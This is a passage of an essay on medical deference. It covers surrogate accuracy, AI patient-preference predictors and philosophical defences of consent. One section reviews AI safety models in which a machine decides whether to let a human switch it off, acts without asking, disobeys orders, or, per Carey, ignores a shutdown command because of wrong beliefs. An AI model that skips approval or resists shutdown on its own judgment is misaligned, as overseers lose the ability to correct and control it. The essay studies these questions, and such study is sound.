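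Surrogates make these errors partly because they tend to assume the patient shares their preferences. A study reported in *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) suggests that surrogates' own values influence whether they recommend life-sustaining treatment for people with dementia. Even so, relatives may predict patients' wishes better than doctors do, so knowing the person probably helps.

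*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which understates their accuracy if chance means a coin toss. But doing better than a coin toss is easy when most people want the same thing. In the Swiss survey, 94.6 percent wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if an accident or illness left them incapacitated with little hope of recovery. A stranger who gave that answer for everyone would be right for about 19 people in 20. For some decisions, then, knowing what people in general want is more useful than knowing the patient.

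### Preference predictors

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using such regularities to build a statistical model called a preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people what they would want in various medical situations, and record their age, sex, religion, education, health, attitudes and relevant experiences. When a patient lost capacity, the model would compare her with the people in the survey and estimate the probability that she would want each treatment. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and notes that the formal proposal came before AI was widely used.

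Critics replied that this uses the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose most retired Catholic men in a survey would refuse a ventilator. That is a reason to expect a retired Catholic man to refuse one, but it isn't his reason for refusing, and the prediction would be the same even if he had spent his life disagreeing with other retired Catholic men. To answer these critics, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor in 2024. It would be a large language model trained further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, interviews, questionnaires and health records. They call it a "digital psychological twin".

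The same group has since replied to all the published criticism it could find. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. They imagine the model citing evidence for its predictions, such as a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke. The man's family could then judge whether the email still reflected his views.

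Several critics doubt that personal data will reveal what a patient would choose, because people use social media to show the version of themselves they want others to see. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* also objects that predicting what someone would write is different from predicting which treatment they would choose. A woman who posts cheerfully about beating cancer may be posting for her children. Earp and colleagues answer that people also try to make a good impression when they write formal instructions for their care, and that a model could leave out social media altogether. These replies address the first objection better than the second. Only tests can show whether a model can predict someone's medical choices from their words.

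### How accurate the predictors are

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the personalised predictor, helped carry out the first such test of machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss people, from the same long-running survey that Meier and colleagues used, to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in health records, and a third also used details of the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, on people whose answers were not used in training.

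The best model's advantage over the partners is less impressive than it sounds. Among the 667 people in Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3 percent wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar in the larger group, a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about 63 percent of the time. The best model would have made only about a fifth fewer errors than that program, and it would still be wrong about nearly three people in ten.

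Language models do better on questions outside medicine. The usual benchmark is how consistently people repeat their own answers when asked the same questions again later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reviews two such experiments. In one, from 2024, models given material from interviews and surveys with each person reproduced answers to a general social survey 86 percent as well as the people themselves did. In the other, models given more than 500 of a person's earlier responses predicted new ones with 71.7 percent accuracy, about 88 percent of the human benchmark. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82 percent of the time.

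Personal data may account for little of that success. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared models that had detailed information about a person with simpler methods. On its measure of accuracy, random answers scored 0.629 out of 1, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734. Giving the model a full personal history improved on that only modestly, and was not significantly more accurate than giving it only demographic data. Full histories did make the predictions track differences between people somewhat better. Newer models may predict better from the same data, but so far the case for a personalised predictor over Rid and Wendler's simpler one rests more on respect for the individual than on accuracy.

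Shalowitz's review and the Swiss experiment also share a weakness, because both compared predictions with what people said about situations they were not in. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* recommends collecting preferences only from people who are actually sick, because hypothetical answers are "of dubious value". Earp and colleagues recognise that predictions about real cases are nearly impossible to check. Patients who are unconscious can't confirm a prediction, some die without waking, and those who recover may have changed because of the illness. Earp and colleagues propose comparing predictors with relatives on the same imperfect tests. This is fair, but a method could do better than relatives and still be poor at predicting what a dying person wants.

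In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 surrogates who had made these decisions for relatives supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had tried to do what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. Many of the 26 insisted that surrogates should control how a predictor was used, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. That fear fits Mill's remark about who cares most, since a hospital could predict a patient's wishes perfectly and still use the predictor for its own benefit.

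### Outperforming a competent patient

Rid, Wendler, Earp and their colleagues propose preference predictors for patients who cannot decide, and want relatives and doctors to use them alongside other evidence. A competent patient can answer for herself. But if software could know her values better than she does, the second claim in the argument for deference would be false, and the argument would fail for her too.

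If the aim is to predict which treatment a patient will choose today, no predictor can do better than her own choice. A predictor could outperform her only on questions she can get wrong, such as what she would choose if she fully understood the facts, or which treatment she will be glad of in five years.

Software with data on how thousands of angina patients reacted to a decision aid might well predict that a particular man would drop his plan for surgery once informed, even while he was still sure that he wanted it. But the doctor could simply give him the decision aid and ask him again. The prediction would matter only if there was no time to explain, or if no explanation could make him understand.

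Whether a patient will be glad later is a more serious problem for the argument, because nobody can ask his future self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. Even critics of the personalised predictor have pointed out that patients often predict their own future preferences badly. Suppose a man with a gangrenous foot refuses an amputation because he thinks life without the foot would be unbearable. A program that has been right for 95 percent of similar patients predicts that within a year he would be glad to have had the operation. He may still know best how he feels today, but he will have to live with the result for years, and the program seems to predict how he will feel then better than he can.

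No system has shown accuracy close to that. In the experiment with 500 responses per person, people's earlier answers still predicted their later ones better than the model did. But it would be unwise to defend patients' right to decide by assuming that software will never catch up.

Even a very accurate program would not by itself justify overruling the man. The prediction is a fact about his situation, and the doctor can tell him what it is and how often the program has been right. He might then change his mind. If he still refused, that would be some evidence that he was one of the 5 percent, though he might also be frightened. The argument from knowledge would then support deferring to him only to the extent that his reaction added information the program had missed.

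### Values that form in the course of deciding

Defenders of deference can reply that predictors treat a patient's values as already settled, when people partly work out their values by making decisions. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) gives a small example, in which fifteen people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them in case they lost capacity. They set their preferences and then worked through five scenarios, during which nine revised at least one preference. One participant had given pain and cost the highest weight, five, but cut both to one after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be burdensome. Lifestyle preferences stayed stable, while goals of care and the weights given to pain and cost varied more.

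Fifteen people are too few to show how common this is, and some of them may have discovered what they had wanted all along. In principle, software could also predict where a person's deliberation would lead, just as a friend may know, before you have thought it through, that you will turn down a job. The reply is more convincing when the result depends on how the deliberation goes. If a woman would choose surgery after a sensible conversation with her sister, but hormone therapy after a sensible conversation with a former patient, there may be no single answer to predict before she has talked to either of them. Someone still has to decide, and it is hard to see why that should be anyone but her.

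### Past choices and present values

A predictor learns about a patient from what she wrote, said and chose. Most people's end-of-life wishes remain stable, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of people changed theirs unpredictably. Serious illness can change what people care about. A man who wrote in 1990 that he would never want to live without speech may feel differently after a stroke takes his speech, if he can still enjoy his grandchildren's visits.

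The possibility that a patient's wishes have changed is a reason for caution when she cannot decide, but not a reason to prefer relatives to a model, since they also rely on memories of what she used to say. Earp and colleagues point out that a model could include data from the weeks before she lost capacity, which a distant relative would not have. The objection is much stronger for a competent patient, because the doctor can ask her now, and her answer will reflect any change of heart that earlier records miss.

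That advantage applies only to present values. The man who refuses the amputation knows that he cannot bear the thought of it today, but he has no better access to his feelings a year from now than to anyone else's, and past patients' experience may be the best evidence of how he will feel. With better predictions, his doctor will know if his present and future preferences conflict, but not which of them should count.

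### Prediction and permission

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question in substituted judgment, what the patient would have decided, from the moral claim that her doctors ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question. Accepting its answer about an unconscious patient makes sense partly because she cannot give permission.

When a patient can speak, correctly predicting her answer does not replace asking her. Suppose a surgeon knows for certain that a woman would agree to have a tumour removed, and he removes it without asking her while she is under anaesthetic for an examination. Even though she would have chosen the operation, she could still complain that he had no right to do it, and under *Schloendorff* a court would agree with her unless there was an emergency.

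Many people will share her reaction, but the argument from knowledge can't explain it. The surgeon knew the medicine and, in this example, her values. If he still wronged her, patients' claim to decide can't rest only on knowing themselves better than anyone else does.

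## When deferring to the less informed gives better results

A doctor who cares only about results may still get better results by deferring to patients. Whether he does depends mainly on how often he and his patients would each choose correctly, and on how trustworthy he is.

Suppose an operation that relieves pain but requires a long recovery is worth +10 to 60 percent of patients and −10 to the other 40 percent, while going without it is worth 0. A doctor who operates on everyone produces an average result of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

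If patients choose, the result depends on the probability p that a patient correctly judges whether the treatment suits her. The 60 percent whom it suits gain 10 when they judge correctly, and the other 40 percent lose 10 when they misjudge. The average gain is therefore 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4. Patients who are right 90 percent of the time average 5, and patients who are always right would average 6. Letting patients choose gives better results than treating everyone as long as they are right more than 60 percent of the time.

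An expert could instead predict which patients the treatment suits and treat only those. If his predictions are right with probability q, the average is 10q − 4, so deferring to patients gives better results only if p is greater than q. An expert who is right 95 percent of the time averages 5.5, which is better than deferring to the patients. One who was right 71 percent of the time, like the best model in the Swiss resuscitation study, would average only 3.1.

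### How explanation changes the comparison

Doctors can raise p by explaining the operation. A patient who knows what she cares about but not what the operation involves might judge correctly 70 percent of the time, which gives an average of 3. If an honest explanation brings her to 90 percent, the average rises to 5. A doctor who mentioned only the benefits could lower p, and then cite his patients' poor choices as a reason to choose for them.

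The expert can also tell patients what he predicts and how often he is right. Suppose half of patients are certain whether they want the treatment and are always right, while the other half are unsure and right 80 percent of the time, so that patients still average 90 percent. If the unsure patients follow the expert and the certain ones follow their own judgment, 97.5 percent of decisions are correct and the average result is 5.75, which is better than the expert or the patients do alone. But this works only if patients know when to be unsure, and many people who did badly on tests of understanding felt well informed.

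Suppose instead that every patient is right 90 percent of the time, and that each patient's mistakes are independent of the expert's. When the expert recommends the treatment, there is a 97 percent chance that it suits the patient. If she objects, the chance drops to 76 percent. Her objection is evidence against the treatment, but someone interested only in results would still overrule her.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. The value of consulting a person comes entirely from the cases where her answer would change the best action. They tested the idea with five radiologists and an AI classifier on 500 chest X-rays. On average, the radiologists' readings made the predictions considerably more accurate. But when a false alarm counted as five times worse than a missed disease, the system acted only if the estimated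 probability of disease was above five-sixths. At that threshold, the reading never changed the best action for 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and disease.

Shah and colleagues treat the relative seriousness of the two errors as known. In medicine it often depends on what the patient values, so her answer can matter even when she has nothing to add to the diagnosis.

### When the expert may be untrustworthy

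Now suppose that one time in ten the expert proposes something worth −10 to everyone. He may have misread a scan, or he may earn money from a useless procedure. If he acts unchecked, the average falls to 0.9 × 5.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.95. If patients can refuse, and are right 90 percent of the time about these proposals too, the average is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 4.4, so deferring to patients now gives the better result even though they are less accurate.

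| Who decides | Expert always trustworthy | One proposal in ten harms everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats everyone | 2 | 0.8 |
| Expert acts on his predictions | 5.5 | 3.95 |
| Patient decides | 5 | 4.4 |
| Expert proposes, patient may refuse | 5.1 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the expert offers the ordinary treatment only to patients he thinks it suits. Patients can refuse a treatment but can't demand one, and this arrangement gives the best results when the expert is sometimes untrustworthy. A patient's objection is now worth heeding, though it wasn't before, because a proposal she objects to has only about a one in three chance of being good for her.

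Letting the expert act unchecked gives worse results than deferring to the patient once more than about 1 in 19 proposals is harmful. If a harmful proposal does 100 units of harm instead of 10, as a fatal one might, the threshold is about 1 in 180. A patient's veto can therefore improve results even when the expert is nearly always reliable, if the expert's rare failures are harmful enough.

It also has to work when those failures occur. In the original example, letting the patient decide gives better results than leaving the expert unchecked only if she rejects more than 45 percent of the harmful proposals. She would probably object if a surgeon proposed to operate on the wrong leg, but she is much less likely to notice that an operation is needless if he has taken care to make it sound necessary. An expert who wants to mislead her will choose proposals of that kind.

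An expert can want something different from the person he advises without being malicious. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that patients sensibly leave decisions to doctors who spend less time on their case than the patients would like. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She knows nothing more, so she opens it and averages 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing for her. If he wanted exactly what she wants, he would get her an average of 2.33. But Bob values every opened box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. With the choices the paper lists for him, she would average 1.92, which is less than she gets by choosing for herself.

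They also prove that Alice should trust someone with every possible decision only if learning what he believes and wants would lead her to share his preferences. Trusting him with one kind of decision requires much less. A patient might reasonably let a surgeon choose the stitches but not whether to operate, especially if the surgeon earns more from operating.

### The off-switch game

The computer science paper *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine should let a person stop it. In the model, a robot, which can stand for any AI system, aims only to do what is best for a human who can switch it off. It is considering an action but does not know how good the action would be for her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. Switching off is worth 0.

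If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. If it also thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good and the expected harm from the cases where it is bad. In the treatment example these are 6 and 4, so a robot that knew only how many patients the treatment suits would gain 4 by asking a patient who judged perfectly, raising the expected benefit from 2 to 6.

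This reason to defer comes from uncertainty about what the human wants. A robot that is certain of her preferences gains nothing by asking, and loses by it if she might make a mistake. When she can err and the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how strongly her approval depends on the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deference gives better results when the robot is unsure and her answers reflect what is good for her, but not when the robot is confident and her answers are close to random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

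Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what people want would seldom propose anything useful, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that a little human error can remove an AI's incentive to defer. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, but less than 40 if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time. People misreport what they want, sometimes even to themselves, so a higher error rate is easy to imagine.

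Neth accepts that a machine with reasonable starting beliefs should not defer when the human is probably wrong. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without requiring designers to get the machine's view of human preferences right beforehand. Once people can err, that view determines whether the machine defers. Neth also notes that listening is different from deferring. A machine might listen to Alice's answer because the information is useful and then book the hotel anyway, just as a doctor might ask for a patient's opinion and then override it.

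### Obeying people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot a series of orders. She knows her own preferences but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot can learn what she wants from her orders, and it may disobey them.

If the robot's model of the human is correct, acting on its best estimate of her preferences never does worse on average than obeying every order. The two do equally well only if she never errs. In the long run, obedience falls furthest behind when she makes the most mistakes. At first, though, the robot may gain less by disobeying someone who errs often, because it learns less about what she wants from her confused orders. The robot is then like an expert in the treatment example whose q rises with experience until it passes p.

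The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person giving the orders cares about. In simulations, such a robot could do worse than one that always obeyed, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. Similarly, a surgeon who thinks that patients care only about pain and survival will think a violinist is making a mistake when she refuses an operation because it might numb her fingertips. A robot whose model included irrelevant concerns as well as the real ones was more obedient and still learned to do better than one that always obeyed.

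Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot should obey for a trial period and check how many of her orders make sense under its model. If too many don't, it should suspect that the model is wrong and keep obeying. A doctor whose patients keep refusing for no reason he can see might likewise ask what he has missed before concluding that they are irrational. Milli and colleagues also think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

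More evidence does not always correct a bad model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a robot with the wrong starting beliefs or the wrong account of what people value may never learn the truth and may ignore a command to shut down.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Patients rarely know everything their doctors know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information but keeps the other assumptions that favour deference. The human is perfectly rational, both sides want the same result, asking carries no penalty, and they play only once.

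Their main example concerns an AI that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. An AI that has only the human's goals should therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the human reasons perfectly.

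The problem disappears if the AI tells her which code it has, because she can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. By the same reasoning, if the human can tell the AI everything she knows, it never needs to defer. The argument from knowledge has the same symmetry, and favours the patient only if facts are easier to pass on than values.

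Partial disclosure has less predictable effects. Giving the human and the AI more information or more ways to communicate never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but it can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example with three versions of the operating system, the best plan is for the AI always to ask if the human knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, the AI should run one type of code without asking. Telling patients a little more may therefore not lead an adviser who cares only about results to leave more decisions to them.

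A warning also has to be believable. In Yunjin Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a warehouse robot discovers that a shelf is about to collapse. Its supervisor cannot see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30 percent. Fetching an item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so she expects an average value of 49. If she treats the robot's request for approval as routine, she will say yes. Asking also carries a penalty, so the robot does not ask, and the shelf collapses. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she stops the robot as soon as it asks.

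Tong concludes that requests for oversight should be credible, and that one way to make them credible is to keep them rare. This counts against the long lists of risks that the doctors in Singapore used to protect themselves, because a patient who hears a warning before every procedure can't tell which warning should make her refuse.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the machine and the human want the same result. They show that deference can fail even then, but they can't measure the value of a veto when the adviser has other aims, which is when it was most valuable in the treatment example. Herrmann and colleagues allow for different aims, but Alice must already have some idea of how far Bob's aims differ from hers.

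The models also treat people's preferences as fixed. Neth sets aside the possibility that a proposal changes what Alice wants, and warns that a machine might have an incentive to make her easier to please. In the treatment example, a doctor could likewise raise his score by persuading patients to like whatever he had planned. His predictions would become more accurate, though he would have learned nothing about what patients wanted before they met him.

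Having the choice may also be valuable. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot designed to protect people's ability to achieve whatever goals they have. The robot would ask for confirmation in case people had made a mistake. It would also commit to responding to their commands in known ways, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

In the off-switch game and in Garber and colleagues' version of it, an action is worth the same whether the machine takes it alone or waits for the human to approve it. The surgeon who removed a tumour without permission would therefore score as well as one who had it, so these models leave out the patient's complaint that he didn't ask.

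## Reasons to defer that do not depend on who knows more

If the surgeon who removed a tumour without asking wronged his patient, it was not because he didn't know what she wanted. Philosophers have proposed several other reasons why he might have wronged her. Two cases help to test these reasons: the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, and the man who refuses a safe, urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding.

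The Witness knows that he may die. The mistaken patient risks only a moderate disability, but there is no time to put him right.

An expert who knew both men's values and cared only about satisfying those values would leave the Witness alone, because the Witness cares more about obeying his faith than about surviving. But he would operate on the mistaken patient, who wants to avoid the disability. Medical practice requires him to leave the mistaken patient alone too. If that requirement is right, something other than knowledge must explain why.

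### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people should rule because they know best. His reply is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. But authority, as he defines it, is a moral power to create duties by giving commands, and knowing what should be done is not enough to give someone that power. Similarly, he says a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent. A cardiologist who sits next to you on a train doesn't gain a right to treat you by noticing that you need treatment.

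In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that there can be legitimate bosses and denies only that "because I know best" is enough to make someone one. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that it is at least a better reason than "because there are more of us". That may be a fair objection to majority rule, but it doesn't apply to a patient who refuses surgery, because the patient isn't claiming the authority of a majority.

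Expertise may sometimes create a duty to obey if a further premise connects the two. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, thinks the best candidate is that following an expert can help people do what they already have reason to do. Following an expert helps in this way only if they can reliably tell who the expert is. The mistaken patient may be wrong to ignore a surgeon's instructions because they would help him avoid a disability, but they cannot help the Witness follow his religion.

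Even so, the surgeon may not be entitled to operate. Estlund points out that if you wrongly refuse to lend someone your car, they still have no right to take it. He thinks refusing to accept a duty is different. Suppose a neighbour who has recently done a lot for you asks you to help clean his garage under his direction. If you wrongly refuse, you may still have a duty to follow his directions, though he has no right to force you. Surgery is like taking the car because it interferes with the patient rather than only giving him a duty.

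This argument doesn't assume that the two parties are roughly equal in ability. It leaves open whether the missing premise can be supplied, and Estlund later considered whether a large enough gap in competence could supply it.

### Preventing abuse and keeping trust

Some philosophers defend consent as a protection against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. An honest surgeon who operated on the mistaken patient without his permission would not deceive or exploit him. The operation would be an assault only if the surgeon needed that permission, which is what these philosophers are trying to show.

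A defender can reply that the rule has to cover every surgeon, including those who would call any inconvenient refusal a mistake. This is a good reason for a strict rule as long as honest surgeons are hard to tell from the others. If supervisors could catch nearly all abuse, an exception for simple mistakes might prevent more harm than it caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who defends consent by its consequences must also count damage to health, and that serious damage is usually worse than being deceived.

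Consent can protect patients from abuse even when they know less than their doctors, as long as the patients or someone acting for them can recognise the abuse.

Requiring consent may also preserve public trust. People who expect doctors to ignore their refusals may avoid hospitals or medical trials, or decline to register as organ donors. This is a strong reason to respect the Witness's refusal, since other members of his faith would probably hear if doctors overrode it. It is a weaker reason to defer to the mistaken patient, because many people might trust doctors more if they knew that doctors would rescue them from a simple error.

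The argument from public trust makes the wrong depend on whether anyone finds out. If a doctor secretly gave the Witness blood while he slept, and no test could reveal it, public trust would not suffer, but the doctor would still have wronged him. Some philosophers therefore say that the doctor betrays the trust this patient has placed in him. That would explain why a secret transfusion wrongs the Witness, but a stranger who forced blood into him would wrong him about as much, even though he had never trusted the stranger.

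People can trust experts without being their equals, as passengers trust pilots whose decisions they cannot assess. If experts overrode refusals rarely and openly, and patients were nearly always glad afterwards, the public might accept this. Preventing abuse and maintaining public trust are therefore weaker reasons to defer when the expert is reliably benevolent and well supervised.

### Autonomy as having the last word

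Since the 1970s, bioethicists have mostly defended consent by appealing to autonomy. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote a standard bioethics textbook, describe an autonomous person as acting freely on a plan they have chosen, much as an independent government runs its own territory.

Some Jehovah's Witnesses believe that they must refuse blood, but not that a transfusion forced on them would damn them or damage their integrity. Forcing a transfusion on such a man would take away one decision and might give him decades in which to make others. Many people think that running your own life makes it better, but if autonomy mattered only for that reason, it would be hard to explain why his doctor must let him die.

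Followers of Immanuel Kant avoid this problem by holding that we must respect people's autonomy whether or not it is good for them. They find it harder to explain why we should defer to the mistaken patient. On a common view, his choice isn't autonomous because it rests on a misunderstanding, so forcing the operation on him would not violate his autonomy. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary.

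There are two ways to resist this conclusion. *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance* denies that mistakes make a decision less autonomous, though it holds that valid consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that paternalists wrong people by replacing those people's judgment with their own, and that respect requires deference even to people who reason imperfectly. But he thinks a large enough benefit may outweigh this objection, and that overriding people is generally less serious when they don't know what they are doing.

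*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) separates two values that people call autonomy. Non-alienation means that your life follows your own deep commitments, and sovereignty means that you have the last word. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Eating less salt would not threaten anything he deeply cares about. But if he insists and she still refuses, she is making a decision that belongs to him.

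Enoch then compares two patients who refuse blood, a Christian Scientist acting on her faith and a man who fears needles and wishes he didn't. Giving either of them blood by force would override their sovereignty, and in her case it would also attack commitments central to who she is. If both fell unconscious, Enoch thinks there would be no serious problem with treating the man, but her faith would still count against treating her. He leaves open whether doctors may ever treat either of them by force while they are conscious.

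An expert who knew a patient's values perfectly could avoid alienating her without asking her, but he would not be respecting her sovereignty, because knowing what she would decide does not mean that she has decided it. This explains the complaint against the surgeon who removed the tumour, since he made the woman's decision for her even though he did what she would have wanted.

The Witness can appeal to both values. The mistaken patient's deep commitments favour the operation, so only sovereignty protects him. Sovereignty does not always seem to rule out a rescue, however. Enoch adapts an example from Mill in which a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and nobody can warn him in time because they don't share a language. It may be permissible to hold him back. But he can still cross once an interpreter has explained the danger, whereas the patient can't undo an operation. Holding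 a man back is also a much smaller intrusion than operating on him.

Sovereignty does not depend on being as wise as other people, so Enoch keeps his even if his daughter knows far more about salt than he does. Cholbi's account does involve comparing people, because he thinks paternalists treat others as inferior in judgment. If an expert's judgment really is superior, the patient can't complain that the expert is wrong about that. But Cholbi regards the intrusion as the basic wrong and the insult of being treated as inferior as a result of it, so the patient could still object to the intrusion.

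A patient can't be entitled to make every decision that affects his health. For example, he can't decide his own place on the waiting list for a liver. If autonomy only means having the last word on the decisions that belong to him, we can't use it to work out which decisions those are.

### Ownership and the inescapable body

One possible reason to let patients decide about surgery is that it happens to their bodies. A doctor who examined a man's testicles for cancer without his permission would seriously wrong him. Checking a mole on his cheek for cancer from across a desk would hardly matter, even without permission. Neither examination has to interfere much with his plans, so the difference seems to come from touching an intimate part of his body.

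The philosopher John Locke wrote that "every Man has a Property in his own Person". If people own their bodies, they can refuse treatment for foolish reasons, just as a homeowner can turn away a plumber he badly needs. The plumber's greater knowledge gives him no share in the house, so the argument doesn't assume that patients know as much as their doctors. Self-ownership protects the mistaken patient as fully as the Jehovah's Witness. It also protects a woman under anaesthetic from a surgeon who wants to try an experimental procedure on her, although she isn't deciding anything at the time.

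But saying that people own their bodies may only be another way of saying that they have the final say over them. The comparison with property also fits medicine imperfectly. Violations of property are not usually a matter of degree, yet touching someone's genitals without consent is far worse than touching their cheek. Ownership also doesn't explain why doctors must disclose risks, since people who ask to use your property seldom have to make sure you understand their plans.

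The philosopher Gerald Dworkin offers a deeper reason for treating the body as special. If his architect ignores his wishes and he dislikes the house, he can live elsewhere, but, he writes, "I cannot move from my body." On this view, control over the body protects a person's integrity, the sense of being a whole person and not something for others to use.

Dworkin's remark supports letting a mistaken patient refuse surgery only if operating on him by force would be a different kind of injury from leaving him disabled. He can't move out of a disabled body either, so if what matters is that he will have to live with the result, an expert who could give him a better result has a reason to operate. Forced surgery is plausibly a different kind of injury, because a disability that nobody inflicted limits what he can do without putting him under another person's control.

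It is less clear exactly what integrity rules out. The bioethicist Dan Brock imagined a doctor who could cure an unwilling patient with a magic wand, without cutting the skin. Many people would probably accept the wand more readily than the straps and scalpel in the mistaken patient's case, which suggests that they object partly to physical force. Anyone who would still object to the wand must think the patient is entitled to decide what happens to his body even when nobody touches it.

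The argument from bodily integrity assumes even less equality between patient and expert than the argument from self-ownership does. A confused patient who lacks capacity may still feel violated when nurses hold her down, which is a reason to avoid forcing treatment on her even though she can't make the decision herself. Neither argument becomes much weaker when the expert means well or has good supervisors, since the body still belongs to the patient.

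### Why a kindly master is still a master

Bioethicists have paid less attention to non-domination, the ideal that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not they use it. Interference can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. The classic example is the Roman slave, who was unfree even if a kind master let him go wherever he liked, because he still needed the master's permission.

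Suppose doctors at a hospital could overrule any refusal, but were so tolerant that they almost never did. The Witness would go home without a transfusion, just as he would now. Pettit would still object, because the Witness's freedom would depend on the doctors' tolerance. Letting doctors overrule only mistaken patients would put everyone else in a similar position, since doctors would decide which refusals were mistakes.

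Pettit separates the worry that a powerful person will probably harm you from the complaint that they have power over you. The worry fades if the person proves benevolent, but you can still complain that they have the power, however unlikely they are to use it. This could explain why people may leave a medical trial at any time, even if they freely promised to stay. Holding them to the promise would put them under the researchers' control.

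Critics reply that this condemns too many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but never would. A loving caregiver is likewise physically able to throw a dependent person down the stairs. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would say that only actual or attempted interference counts as domination, but this implies that a woman who avoids her husband's interference by constantly flattering him is not dominated, which is hard to believe. Pettit's defenders can also answer that laws against violence restrain giants and caregivers by threatening them with punishment.

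That answer suggests that supervision might weaken the objection to a benevolent expert, since Pettit holds that outside checks reduce domination and good character does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether non-domination can fully explain informed consent, because some doctors are already monitored too closely to mistreat patients with impunity, yet most people think these doctors must still let patients decide.

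Suppose the law allowed doctors to operate on a mistaken patient only after an independent court had confirmed the mistake. The doctor would no longer have arbitrary power over him. Pettit could reply that institutions can dominate people too, so the court would need checks of its own. With those checks, non-domination would be only a weak objection to the operation, and the patient would have to appeal to sovereignty or to the fact that the body is his.

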